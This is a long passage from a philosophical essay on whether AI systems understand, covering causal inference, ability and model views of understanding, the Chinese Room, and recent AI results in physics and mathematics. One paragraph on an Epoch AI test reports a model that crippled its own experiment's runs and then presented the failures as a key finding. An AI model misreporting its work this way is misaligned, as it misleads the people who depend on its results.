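In the simplest example that Bareinboim and colleagues give, the background variables U₁ and U₂ are the numbers on two fair dice. An observer sees only their sum X and their difference Y:

X = U₁ + U₂

Y = U₁ − U₂

If the observer sees that X is 2, both dice must show 1, so the difference must be 0 and P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1. Suppose instead that someone reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show. Pearl writes this intervention as do(X = 2). The do-operator replaces the equation for X with the constant 2 and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The dice fall as before, so P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) is 1/6, the chance of rolling a double.

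Confusing the two probabilities can be dangerous. In another of their examples, a quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Only resistant patients show a certain symptom, and doctors give a drug mainly to patients who show it. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of the others. Yet if doctors gave the drug to everyone, only 25% would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40% would. The drug helps resistant patients but kills the rest. It looks effective in the records because most patients who receive it are resistant. A system trained on these records could predict survival well and still give harmful advice about whom to treat.

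The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitable causal process from outside the system, with "no essential connection with human action". The process must affect the outcome only through the variable it sets. For example, a storm that cuts a factory's power is an intervention on the power supply if it affects the factory's output only by cutting the power.

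### What a log and a trial cannot settle

Suppose a log records once a day whether a flap in an air duct is open (X = 1) or shut (X = 0), and whether a fan is running (Y = 1) or off (Y = 0). The flap is open on half of the days, the fan is running on half, and the two values agree on 90%. So the flap is open and the fan is running on 45% of days, the flap is shut and the fan is off on another 45%, and each of the two mismatches occurs on 5%.

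At least two mechanisms would produce this log. A sensor on the flap may control the fan and fail one time in ten. Or the fan may blow the flap open, and the flap may end up in the wrong position one time in ten. Either way, P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, so someone who sees an open flap should be 90% confident that the fan is running.

Now someone props the flap open with a stick. If the flap controls the fan,

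P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.9

But if the fan moves the flap, the stick makes no difference to the fan, so

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = P(Y = 1) = 0.5

A longer log would not help anyone choose between these answers, because both mechanisms produce the same frequencies. A timer that drives both the flap and the fan could also produce those frequencies. To find out whether the flap controls the fan, someone has to use the stick or already know something about the duct.

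Experiments have a similar limit. Suppose that a fair coin X decides whether a patient receives a treatment (X = 1) or not (X = 0), and let Y be 1 if she survives. A second fair coin, U, which is independent of X, stands for something about the patient that nobody has measured. Compare two equations for survival:

Y = U

Y = X xor U

Here "xor" gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1, and 0 otherwise. If Y = U, the treatment has no effect. Half of the patients would survive with or without it, and the other half would die either way. If Y = X xor U, the treatment determines whether each patient survives. Patients with U = 0 survive only if treated, and patients with U = 1 survive only if untreated.

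| Question | Y = U | Y = X xor U |
|---|---|---|
| How often does each combination of treatment and survival occur? | 1/4 each | 1/4 each |
| What share survives if everyone receives the treatment? | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| What share survives if nobody does? | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A patient received the treatment and died. Would she have lived without it? | No | Yes |

To answer the last question, one first infers U from what happened. The patient has X = 1 and Y = 0. If Y = U, then U is 0. If Y = X xor U, then U is 1, because 1 xor 1 is 0. One then changes X to 0, keeps U as it was, and computes Y again. Y = U still gives 0, but Y = X xor U now gives 1. Bareinboim and colleagues use a nearly identical pair of models and point out that who or what is to blame for the death may depend on which model is true.

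A randomised trial of any size would find 50% survival in both groups under either equation, but the difference matters in practice. If Y = X xor U and researchers learn to measure U, doctors can save every patient by treating only those with U = 0. If Y = U, doctors can't save anyone by measuring U. A trial that recorded U would also show which equation is right, so a counterfactual question that no experiment can answer today may become answerable once researchers can measure a new variable.

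### What the causal hierarchy theorem proves

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that these examples are typical. Under their causal hierarchy theorem, a higher rung almost never "collapses" to a lower one. Interventional questions would collapse to observational ones, for example, if every structural causal model that matched the true model's observations also matched it on the effects of every intervention. Observations alone would then be enough to work out those effects. If someone drew a model at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models, the probability of drawing one with a collapse would be zero.

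For any true model in which variables depend on one another, the proof constructs a rival that produces the same observations through a hidden common cause, as the timer does in the duct. For counterfactuals, the rival changes what would have happened in a small share of cases, in a way that cancels out in the results of every experiment. Neither more data of the same kind nor more computing power can help rule out such a rival.

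The theorem covers inference from data with hardly any assumptions. Under stronger assumptions, observations can be enough to answer causal questions. Someone who knows from the duct's wiring diagram that the flap controls the fan, and that nothing else drives both, can work out the stick's effect from the log. Some general assumptions are enough even without such local knowledge. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, cite a result for continuous variables without hidden common causes. If every effect is linear and the chance factors do not follow a bell curve, observations alone determine the whole causal model.

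Ibeling and Icard also prove that no assumption strong enough to support inferences from experiments to counterfactuals in general can be verified statistically, even by an investigator who knows the temporal order of all the variables.

Both theorems apply to people as well as machines. A person who had only the log would know no more about the stick's effect than a neural network with the same log. If people understand ducts and drugs better than some machine does, they must have other data or better assumptions.

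### Whether passive training rules out understanding

Pearl (2018) drew a stronger conclusion about machines, listing seven tasks that he considered beyond the reach of systems that learn only associations. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes his argument that a system that optimises some property of its data, "while making no reference to the world outside the data", remains on the observational rung. The full argument against language models would be that understanding requires answering interventional questions, that observational data do not determine the answers, and that a system trained by predicting text has only observational data.

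The last premise is wrong because a learner can passively receive data that came from interventions. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the results of an experiment are still interventional data for someone who only reads the paper. The internet contains many reports of people who changed something and saw what happened, from clinical trials to accounts of fixing a faulty program. If the building's log included the entry "propped the flap open, fan did not start", a passive reader would learn something that no number of ordinary entries could provide. The premise is also false for many language models in use, because developers train them further on feedback about their own outputs.

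Lampinen and colleagues tested what a neural network can learn passively, by imitating records of an expert program's actions without acting itself. Each episode took place in a small world of five variables, A to E, with a new pattern of causes. The expert first intervened on every variable to find out what affected what, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. In all the training worlds, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act in worlds where the strongest influence on E ran through D. It experimented, discovered the new link and achieved nearly the best possible reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of simpler rules, including rules based on correlations.

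They also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. In each puzzle, either colour, shape or texture determined which object was correct, and the model could change objects to find out which feature mattered. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the features mattered. Chinchilla could then solve puzzles in which the third mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

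Lampinen and colleagues' results show that a passive learner can acquire a method for discovering causes and apply it to causes absent from its training. The networks did not know the new causes in advance, and in a follow-up experiment they could find them only by intervening. However, the worlds were tiny, and the training records showed an expert performing exactly the kind of experiment the network would need. Lampinen and colleagues do not claim that passive learning works as well as active learning. Their results refute the claim that passive training makes causal learning impossible, but not the weaker claim that it makes causal learning harder.

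### Causal parrots

A critic can accept that text contains the results of interventions and still deny that a language model understands them. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) contrast two ways of learning that air gets colder with altitude. A person can take measurements at many places and work out the relation, or read about it in an encyclopedia. They suggest that only learning from measurements counts as understanding, and that language models merely recite causal facts other people discovered and wrote down.

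Zečević and colleagues describe this as a "loop hole" in the causal hierarchy theorem. The theorem concerns observations of the variables themselves, such as altitude and temperature. But a text can also state what causes what, and that statement is itself data. In their example, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates, probably because rich countries have more of both. A model that had read this explanation could correctly answer that handing out chocolate would not produce laureates, without having learned anything from data on chocolate. They call a structural causal model "meta" if its observable variables encode answers about interventions in another model.

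They conjecture that a language model answers causal questions correctly only when the relevant fact was in its training data and giving that answer reduced its training error. They admit that proving this would require steps that are "arguably infeasible or at least fiendishly difficult to validate", so they instead tested how often models answered correctly. Models of GPT-3's generation did badly, while GPT-4 did much better on the common-sense questions, which they suspected it had seen in training.

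Most people who know that smoking causes cancer learned it from someone else, and few would say that they therefore cannot understand it. So learning a fact by reading rather than measuring does not rule out understanding it. A better test is whether the learner can combine the fact with others to answer a question that is not answered in any text it has seen, which it could not do by repeating text. Someone who understands why air cools with altitude, for example, should be able to read a description of an invented planet and predict what would happen to a weather balloon there.

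The experiments by Lampinen and colleagues are a modest version of such a test, and they count against the universal form of the conjecture. The link from D to E was absent from all the training worlds, so the network cannot have repeated it. The conjecture may still be right about many answers. A language model could recite a familiar fact about aspirin and work out an unfamiliar one about an invented machine.

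### Why robust decisions require causal information

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, start with a system that already makes good decisions when conditions change and ask what must be true of it. They prove that, at least for a large class of problems, the system must have causal knowledge, and that suitable inductive biases alone are not enough.

The duct can illustrate how the proof works. Suppose that an agent bets on whether the fan is running. It cannot see the duct, but it knows that someone has held the fan off with probability q, and has otherwise propped the flap open. Let p be P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), the probability that the fan runs with the flap propped open. The fan is then running with probability (1 − q)p, so the agent should bet that it is running only while

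(1 − q)p > ½

If the flap controls the fan, p is 0.9, and a perfect bettor changes its bet when q passes 4/9. If the fan moves the flap, p is 0.5, and a perfect bettor never bets on the fan when q is above zero. An investigator can therefore vary q, note where the bet changes, and calculate p without looking inside the agent. Richens and Everitt's proof extends this method to many variables. They recover which variables directly affect which, and how strongly, from the agent's best choices under all such mixtures of interventions, for everything that affects the agent's success.

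Real agents are imperfect, so a second theorem allows for regret, the amount by which an agent's average result falls short of the best possible. One can then recover only an approximate causal model. For small regret, the bound on the model's error grows in proportion to the regret, and the model may omit weak causal links. A third theorem is the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions.

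The theorems make demanding assumptions. The agent must cope with interventions on every relevant variable in the environment, although it is allowed to know which intervention has occurred. An agent that copes with fewer interventions may have a less complete causal model. The theorems also cover only decisions that do not change the environment, such as bets and diagnoses, whereas the 2025 theorem on general agents covers agents that act on their surroundings.

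Richens and Everitt show that the agent has learned a causal model in the sense that its choices contain the same information as one, so an investigator could compute the model from them. They do not show that the agent stores this information in any particular form. A table of the best bet for every value of q would also contain it, though an exact table would need infinitely many entries. They put "understanding" in quotation marks when they write that there is no robust control without it, because they mean only that the agent has learned a causal model. Someone who thinks understanding also requires the right inner structure will need further evidence.

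The theorems also do not show that training on any particular data will produce a robust agent. Richens and Everitt stress that if the data do not determine the causal model, no agent can learn it from them. An agent with only the duct's log could not be sure of betting well. But if a system trained on text copes well with a wide range of interventions, its training data or its inductive biases must have supplied causal information. Robustness under changed conditions is therefore much stronger evidence of a causal model than a high score under familiar conditions.

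### When an action counts as an intervention

All of this assumes that we can tell whether someone has performed a given intervention. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows that this is harder than it looks. In its opening dialogue, Sofia is sure that A causes B. She tells Omar to set B to 5 and predicts that A will keep its usual distribution. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A now always equals 1. Sofia tells him that he has intervened on A as well. He keeps trying until he finds an action that leaves A alone, and she declares her prediction confirmed.

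Her prediction could not have failed, because she counts an action as an intervention on B alone only if A keeps its distribution, which is what she predicted. It would also have come true if B caused A. Jørgensen and colleagues prove more generally that if we interpret actions as interventions in this natural way, every causal model that fits the observations also passes every test of its interventional predictions. They also prove that no interpretation can both avoid this circularity and satisfy four intuitively reasonable requirements. They then examine five interpretations that avoid it but may violate some of those requirements.

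When someone tests a machine's causal model, almost any failure can be explained away. Suppose the model implies that an open flap starts the fan, but the fan runs only half the time when someone props the flap open with a stick. A defender can say that the stick must have disturbed the wiring, so the tester did not intervene on the flap alone. Agreeing beforehand that propping the flap open with this stick counts as do(X = 1) makes it possible for the model to fail. But even a correct model will fail if the stick touches a wire, so the tester also needs independent reasons to think the stick affects only the flap. There must be limits on how the model can be matched to the world, just as there must be on how a network's activity can be translated into a board position.

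### Whether the demand is too strong

People often get questions about interventions and counterfactuals wrong. In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) note that people regularly learn and use incomplete and approximate causal models, and even see causes where there are none. Many animals thrive with little ability to reason with an inner model. Lange and Kording think this is largely how it should be, because organisms model the world in order to act in it. If understanding a situation required correct answers to every causal question about it, hardly anyone would qualify as understanding any situation.

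People use counterfactual thinking in ordinary judgements. In Stanford HAI's *Humans Use Counterfactuals to Reason About Causality. Can AI?* (2024), the psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg says that people decide whether one billiard ball caused another to go into a hole by imagining what would have happened without the collision. They judge whether one person helped another in the same way. A small child who puts things into a shopping basket clearly means to help, but to judge whether she did, people have to imagine the trip without her. Gerstenberg expects that AI systems will need this capacity to be more humanlike.

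These observations are consistent if the requirement is a matter of degree and applies to the particular situation. Someone may understand billiards well enough to judge most collisions and still misjudge a shot with heavy spin. Being unable to answer any question about how the shot might have gone differently would count against her understanding. A proponent can therefore require some ability to consider alternatives without requiring perfection. But an animal that acts effectively without any such ability remains a problem for anyone who makes it a necessary condition for understanding and also wants to say that the animal understands its surroundings. It is less of a problem for someone who treats counterfactual answers as evidence, because lacking one kind of evidence does not prove that understanding is absent.

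The inner model also need not be a structural causal model. Lange and Kording observe that people easily transfer what they know about cups to bowls, which is awkward to express in that framework. Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, propose answering a what-if question by holding part of a simulation fixed while it runs. The answers can obey different rules from those of a structural causal model. Suppose that Bea and Cam would each help Alf if he were in trouble, unless they saw that the other was already helping. If he were in trouble, each would look, see nobody there, and set off, so both would go. Arguably, it is also true that Cam would not go if Alf were in trouble and Bea were going. A structural causal model does not allow both statements unless it marks the time at which Bea goes. A system that accepted both might only be interpreting the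 question differently.

Sometimes nobody can know the correct answer. In the treatment example, nobody can tell after the trial whether the patient who died would have lived without the treatment, unless they can measure U. A system that confidently answered "yes" would be right at most half the time if the two equations were equally likely, and its confidence would show that it did not understand the trial. A better answer would be that the trial cannot settle the question, and that the answer depends on whether some patients survive only with the treatment while others survive only without it.

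## The view that understanding is an ability, whatever lies inside

Woodward's account tests a system by the questions it can answer and leaves open how it finds the answers. Some philosophers think understanding consists entirely in abilities like this. On their view, people understand something if they can do things such as explain it, apply it to new cases and spot mistakes about it, and the same would hold for a machine. What happens inside the person or machine makes these abilities possible but is not part of the understanding.

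### Use, know-how and conversation

Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that in most cases the meaning of a word is its use in the language. Later philosophers extended this to understanding. In an example from Chen and colleagues, someone understands the word "bottle" if she can use it appropriately in different contexts. Wittgenstein also argued that having an inner picture is not enough to understand a word. If the word "cube" brings a drawing of a cube to someone's mind, the drawing does not determine what she will call a cube, because with a suitable method of projection it also fits a triangular prism. We have to see how she applies the word to find out what she understands by it.

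In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. He argued against the idea that people act intelligently by first consulting a rule and then following it. People can consult a rule well or badly, since they can pick the wrong rule or misread the right one. If consulting it well required a second rule, consulting the second well would require a third, and so on without end. At some point a person must know how to proceed without consulting anything. This shows that not every intelligent act can begin with consulting something, but it does not rule out inner models that work without anyone consulting them, like the stored number that tracks the counter on the line.

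In Alan Turing's test, proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing meant the test to replace the question of whether machines can think, but he also connected it with understanding. He noted that examiners question students aloud to find out whether they understand something or have "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagined a machine facing such an examination on a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day. When the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, and the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. A student who had only memorised notes on the poem would soon run out of answers to such questions.

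*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reports that language models now reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests. Passing these tests is weaker evidence of understanding than passing Turing's oral examination would be. A short chat covers few topics in any depth, and the judge is looking for signs of a human, so a machine can fail by answering too well.

Alison Hills is more specific about which abilities matter. In *Understanding Why* (2016), she lists what someone who understands why something is so can do. Suppose a road is icy because it rained and the temperature then fell below freezing. Someone who understands why the road is icy can

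- follow another person's explanation of it;
- explain it in her own words;
- conclude from the rain and the frost that the road will be icy;
- draw the corresponding conclusion in a similar case, such as a wet doorstep on a cold night;
- give the right explanation when she learns that the road is icy;
- give the right explanation when she learns that the doorstep is icy.

On Hills's account, understanding why something is so takes more than knowing why. A driver who has heard the explanation on the radio may know why the road is icy and still be unable to apply that explanation to the doorstep. LOOK-UP, the table of falling times, also falls short of Hills's list of abilities, because it can give the distance for a stored time but cannot work out the answer for a similar case.

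### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who called the world its own best model, built machines that acted sensibly without a central model of their surroundings. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), he described robots he had designed in layers, each connecting sensors to actions. In one robot, the lowest layer kept it from bumping into things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places that its sensors picked out.

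Herbert, another robot from his laboratory, collected drink cans from offices. Its arm started to move when the wheels stopped turning, without any message that the robot had reached a can, and its hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between the fingers. If a person handed Herbert a can, the robot would therefore take it away as if it had found the can itself. A robot that planned everything from a stored model of the room would first have had to work out where the extra can had come from.

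Herbert's method works only for things its sensors can detect, and the theorem on general agents suggests that agents need a model to achieve complex goals. Brooks therefore gives good reason to doubt that all intelligent action needs an inner model, but little reason to think that none does.

### What becomes of the criterion

If understanding is an ability, an inner model is at most one way of producing it. Of the two systems described earlier that report the counter's position, one has a stored number and an update rule, and the other has a table for every game of up to ten moves. They give the same answers in those games, so an ability theorist would say they understand the counter's position equally well there. The table fails in a game of eleven moves, so the system with the rule understands more. The rule explains this extra ability, but the ability would count just as much if something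 else had produced it.

On this view, the situation-model criterion is wrong whenever it disagrees with a thorough test of abilities, and otherwise adds nothing. Block's machine, which stores a reply for every conversation, is a hard case for this claim because its abilities come from storage alone.

Even so, a model could be useful evidence of the ability. Nobody can test every game, but an investigator who finds the number and its rule has good reason to expect correct answers in untested games. Chen and colleagues mention this as one reason researchers look inside systems, even if they care only about performance.

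A system's training likewise matters only as evidence. Millière and Buckner describe a "redescription fallacy", the inference that a language model can do nothing but predict text because its developers first trained it to do that. They reply that the first training objective does not fully describe what the finished system does. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) compares such training to evolution, whose simple demands to survive and reproduce led to animals that defend territories and form social bonds.

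### Fifty unpublished problems in physics

If understanding is an ability, the best evidence that machines understand anything comes from their recent work in science. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 research problems from experts in theoretical physics. Each had an answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and, as far as the researchers knew, not publicly available. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. The researchers gave the problems to AI agents, language models with tools for tasks such as running programs and searching the web. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of the 50 correctly, at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

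One problem asks for the Page time, a time scale in black hole physics, in four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper contains the corresponding calculation for five dimensions. A solver has to find or remember that calculation, adapt the equations to four dimensions and solve them numerically, which took one of the paper's authors about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved the problem. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the paper's formulas unchanged, though these hold only in five dimensions. Their mistake is close to pure mimicry, because they reproduced published formulas for a similar problem.

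The researchers first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's other answers as wrong. When they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the human solutions, and in each case the corrected solution agreed with the model. If the model merely wrote what experts tend to write, there would be no particular reason to expect it to give the correct answer where an expert had made a mistake. However, checking only the problems on which the model and the expert disagree would miss any on which both made the same mistake.

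Memory certainly played a part. GPT-6 Astra solved 46 problems without web access, although many of them need detailed formulas from the literature. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised much of that literature. They describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend a known result. They also cannot rule out that some answers leaked, because some experts had used AI tools to work them out. But a model that has memorised a formula for five dimensions must still adapt it to get the answer for four, and the weaker models' mistakes show that this takes a further ability.

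The difference between 46 and 49 also raises the question of which system has the ability. Chen and colleagues distinguish a trained model from the same model with tools or a human helper. They compare the assisted model to graduates who may use pencil and paper for logic. An ability theorist can ascribe somewhat more ability to the model with web access than to the model alone, as long as they specify which one they mean.

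The grading covered only final answers. Hills would also want to know whether the system can explain them. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, is based on the observation that a number that matches the reference answer does not prove the argument behind it valid. It contains 63 problems on deriving published results and 43 on analysing changed theoretical conditions. The remaining failures included missing arguments as well as algebra errors.

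### A proof against the accepted hypothesis

A proof leaves less room for doubt about the argument. In Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the result concerns formulas that consist of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to find out whether some choice of true and false for the variables meets all the conditions at once. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999, held that although faster methods than trying them all exist, the exponent must always grow at least in proportion to n. The new algorithm needs at most about

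2^(c · n · log log n / √(log n))

steps, where c is a constant. As n grows, the factor that multiplies n in the exponent shrinks towards zero, which the hypothesis had ruled out. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October 2026 with no human input, and Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. A version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, confirms that it is correct. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis independently at about the same time.

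The result has no practical use so far. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general formulas with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But the size of the formulas is irrelevant here, because the ability in question is finding and proving a new theorem.

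It is hard to call this mimicry. The text the model learned from could not have contained the result, and a great deal of text suggested the opposite. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) refers to hundreds if not thousands of published results that relied on the hypothesis, so a system that continued the literature in the most typical way would have kept assuming it. Something that merely looked like a proof would also have failed the computer check.

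A sceptic can reply that the system combined techniques it had learned from earlier papers. It no doubt did, but human mathematicians do the same, and if combining known techniques into a correct and surprising proof is mimicry, so is most of mathematics. The sceptic could instead define mimicry as lacking an inner representation of the subject, however good the results. An ability theorist would answer that "mimicry" then no longer describes any shortcoming in what the system can do. Someone who thinks that understanding consists in having a model of the subject can also take the proof as a sign that the system has one. The proof is therefore strong evidence against the view that these systems are mimics, but it does not favour the ability view over the model view.

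### The same model at the office

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the work done by staff at the research group Epoch AI and graded them by the same standards as employees. The two best models, one of them GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

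In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra, the same model that corrected experts in theoretical physics, capped the length of other models' output so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. In Hills's terms, it learned that the runs had failed but gave the wrong explanation. It also missed the simple what-if question of whether those runs would have produced answers under a higher limit.

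Newer models still have this problem. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and had trouble picking out the key findings. Chandra and colleagues report a similar impression from their own work in physics. When they asked agents for new problems, the agents focused on details that a physicist might find uninteresting. When a problem proved too hard, the agents were not good at switching to an easier one that was equally interesting.

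Some of these shortcomings have little to do with understanding. One model lost marks at Epoch for an overcrowded graph, which may reflect poor taste in design. The misread experiment is more serious, because the model had everything it needed to see what had gone wrong. An ability theorist can reconcile these results by treating understanding how to carry out a calculation and understanding what an experiment has shown as different abilities. People who have one often have the other, but the Epoch results are a reason not to infer the second ability from the first in machines.

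### From performances to an ability

The main difficulty for this view is that testers observe only a finite number of performances, never the ability itself, and those performances always fit more than one ability. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to continue a series by adding 2. He writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, convinced that he is doing the same as before. All his answers up to 1,000 were consistent with understanding the instruction. Chen and colleagues raise the same difficulty about EQUATION. If it accurately predicts how objects fall in a vacuum, it might understand falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum.

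Ryle's answer was to look at more performances, and more varied ones. One bull's-eye may be luck, so to find out whether a marksman can shoot, we also consider his other shots, his explanations for his misses and the advice he gives to the person beside him. Variety matters especially when testing machines, because tests designed for people often sample only a narrow range of performances. Law students who do well in the bar exam usually also have legal experience and can generalise to cases that the exam leaves out. GPT-4 scored in the top 10%, but as Chen and colleagues point out, it had no such experience and might not generalise as well.

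Varied tests are still weak evidence if the system has already seen the answers, so the cases must also be new. The surest way to ensure this is to control the training data. Millière and Buckner describe models that learned only from text in which every verb stood next to its subject. The models still chose the correct verb form when many words separated the two. Nobody can control the training data of the largest models so tightly, but testers can use unanswered questions. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) consists of 82 unresolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, chosen because proposed solutions are fairly easy to check.

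Reliability is how often the system succeeds. If the 50 physics problems had been a random sample from a large pool, 49 correct answers would give a 95% confidence interval of about 89% to almost 100% for the true success rate. But the sample was not random, because the organisers invited experts they knew, and each agent attempted the problems only once. The 3-SAT proof is very unlikely to be the result of luck, because every step had to be right, but it does not show how often the same model would succeed on problems of similar difficulty.

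A model's failures should be interpreted as carefully as its successes. In a test that Keller and Eisenmann describe, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and a model has to say what she believes is inside. GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, could handle such stories but often went wrong when the bag was transparent and she could see the popcorn. One researcher concluded that such models probably do not represent beliefs. Later work found that many of these errors disappeared when the story stated that people can see into a transparent bag. The models had failed to infer that she could see the popcorn, which takes a different ability from keeping track of beliefs. Keller and Eisenmann add that it is inconsistent to count every failure as proof that an ability is absent while dismissing every success as memorisation.

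A tester who requires range and novelty must still decide which new cases belong to the ability in question. A fall on the Moon seems a fair test of understanding falling objects, and a fall through honey perhaps less so. To decide, the tester needs some description of the subject, including which changes should affect the answer and which should not. Chen and colleagues ask whether ability-based and model-based accounts are therefore equivalent in practice. An ability theorist can reply that the tester needs a model, but the system only has to pass the test to count as understanding.

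Defenders of the model view think that a model inside the system would also settle what the system will do in untested cases. Wittgenstein's pupil is a problem for them too. He may have the formula "add 2" clearly in mind and still write 1,004 after 1,000, because the formula, like the drawing of the cube, does not determine how it is applied. An investigator who found the formula in his head would still have to observe how he used it.

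## The view that having a model is not enough

Few people would say that a weather simulator understands weather, even though it contains a detailed model of the atmosphere. The simulator divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes and stores the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind in each one. It uses the equations of physics to calculate what every box will contain a few minutes later, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the day being forecast. The stored values correspond to the air as the stored number corresponded to the counter on the line, and the forecast depends on them. A meteorologist can also use the simulator to answer what-if questions, by warming the simulated Atlantic by two degrees or flattening the Alps and running it again.

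Someone who thinks a model is sufficient for understanding would find it hard to argue that the simulator, like the tide predictor, understands only a little. If understanding grows with the detail and accuracy of the model, the simulator understands weather far better than any meteorologist, since no meteorologist mentally tracks millions of boxes of air.

Better forecasts would not remove the puzzle. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics* reports that GenCast and other AI weather models have a systematic bias at the mesoscale, roughly the scale of thunderstorms and sea breezes, but a simulator without this bias would raise the same puzzle. The puzzle would also remain if people learned more from the simulator. According to Eos' *Unveiling What's Under the Hood in AI Weather Models*, such models add little to the science of weather because researchers cannot interpret their parameters, whereas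 an algorithm called WSINDy finds equations that people can read. But a simulator could help people understand the weather without understanding it itself, as a textbook does.

Philosophers have proposed several things that a system with a model might still lack. For each one, we should check whether the weather simulator really lacks it.

### Meaning for the system itself

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argues that we have no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything than to expect a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched. The comparison is less decisive than it sounds, because a simulated calculation produces a real answer. The dispute is over whether understanding is more like rain or more like arithmetic in this respect.

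Searle also gave an argument, the Chinese Room, which targeted a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, Schank's program could answer "no", although the story does not say so, because it contained a representation of what usually happens in restaurants. In the psychologists' terms, it used a schema to fill in a situation.

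Searle imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing that he cannot read and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to which others, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. His answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, which he understands. In the Chinese case he has everything a computer running the program has, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

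The man in the room could also follow the update rule for the counter on the line, with Chinese symbols for "left" and "right". He would then maintain a perfect model of the counter's position without knowing that there was a counter. The same seems true of the weather simulator, whose numbers stand for pressure and wind only because meteorologists read them that way.

Critics who make what Searle calls the systems reply grant that the man does not understand Chinese. They say he is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rules and the stored symbols, and that the whole system may understand Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not know the Chinese word for hamburger. Searle adds that if such a system counted as understanding, there would be no principled way to deny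 that a stomach understands, since it can also be described as processing information.

The model view does supply a principled way to exclude the stomach, because no simple translation would map its states onto restaurants and hamburgers, and those states do not guide answers about restaurants. Memorising the rules is a more interesting case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes how David Cole and Ned Block suggest that a man who memorised them would resemble two people in one head. Cole says that if someone asks the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast, the answers will not be Searle's. Something in a man may therefore do what the man himself cannot. Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, although most people who catch one cannot solve them.

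These replies undermine the step from "the man does not understand" to "nothing in the room understands", but they do not show that anything in the room understands. A critic who cites the fluent answers, or the inner model of a restaurant, relies on the kind of evidence that Searle rejects.

Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, argues that the Chinese Room is persuasive because it relies on a picture of AI that was accurate in 1980. The man in the room follows a fixed rulebook, in which "mountain" and "river" are no more closely related than any other two symbols. A trained network gives related words related internal states, and networks trained separately on pictures and on text arrange things in similar ways. Kim does not think this refutes Searle, noting that a thermostat tracks temperature without understanding heat.

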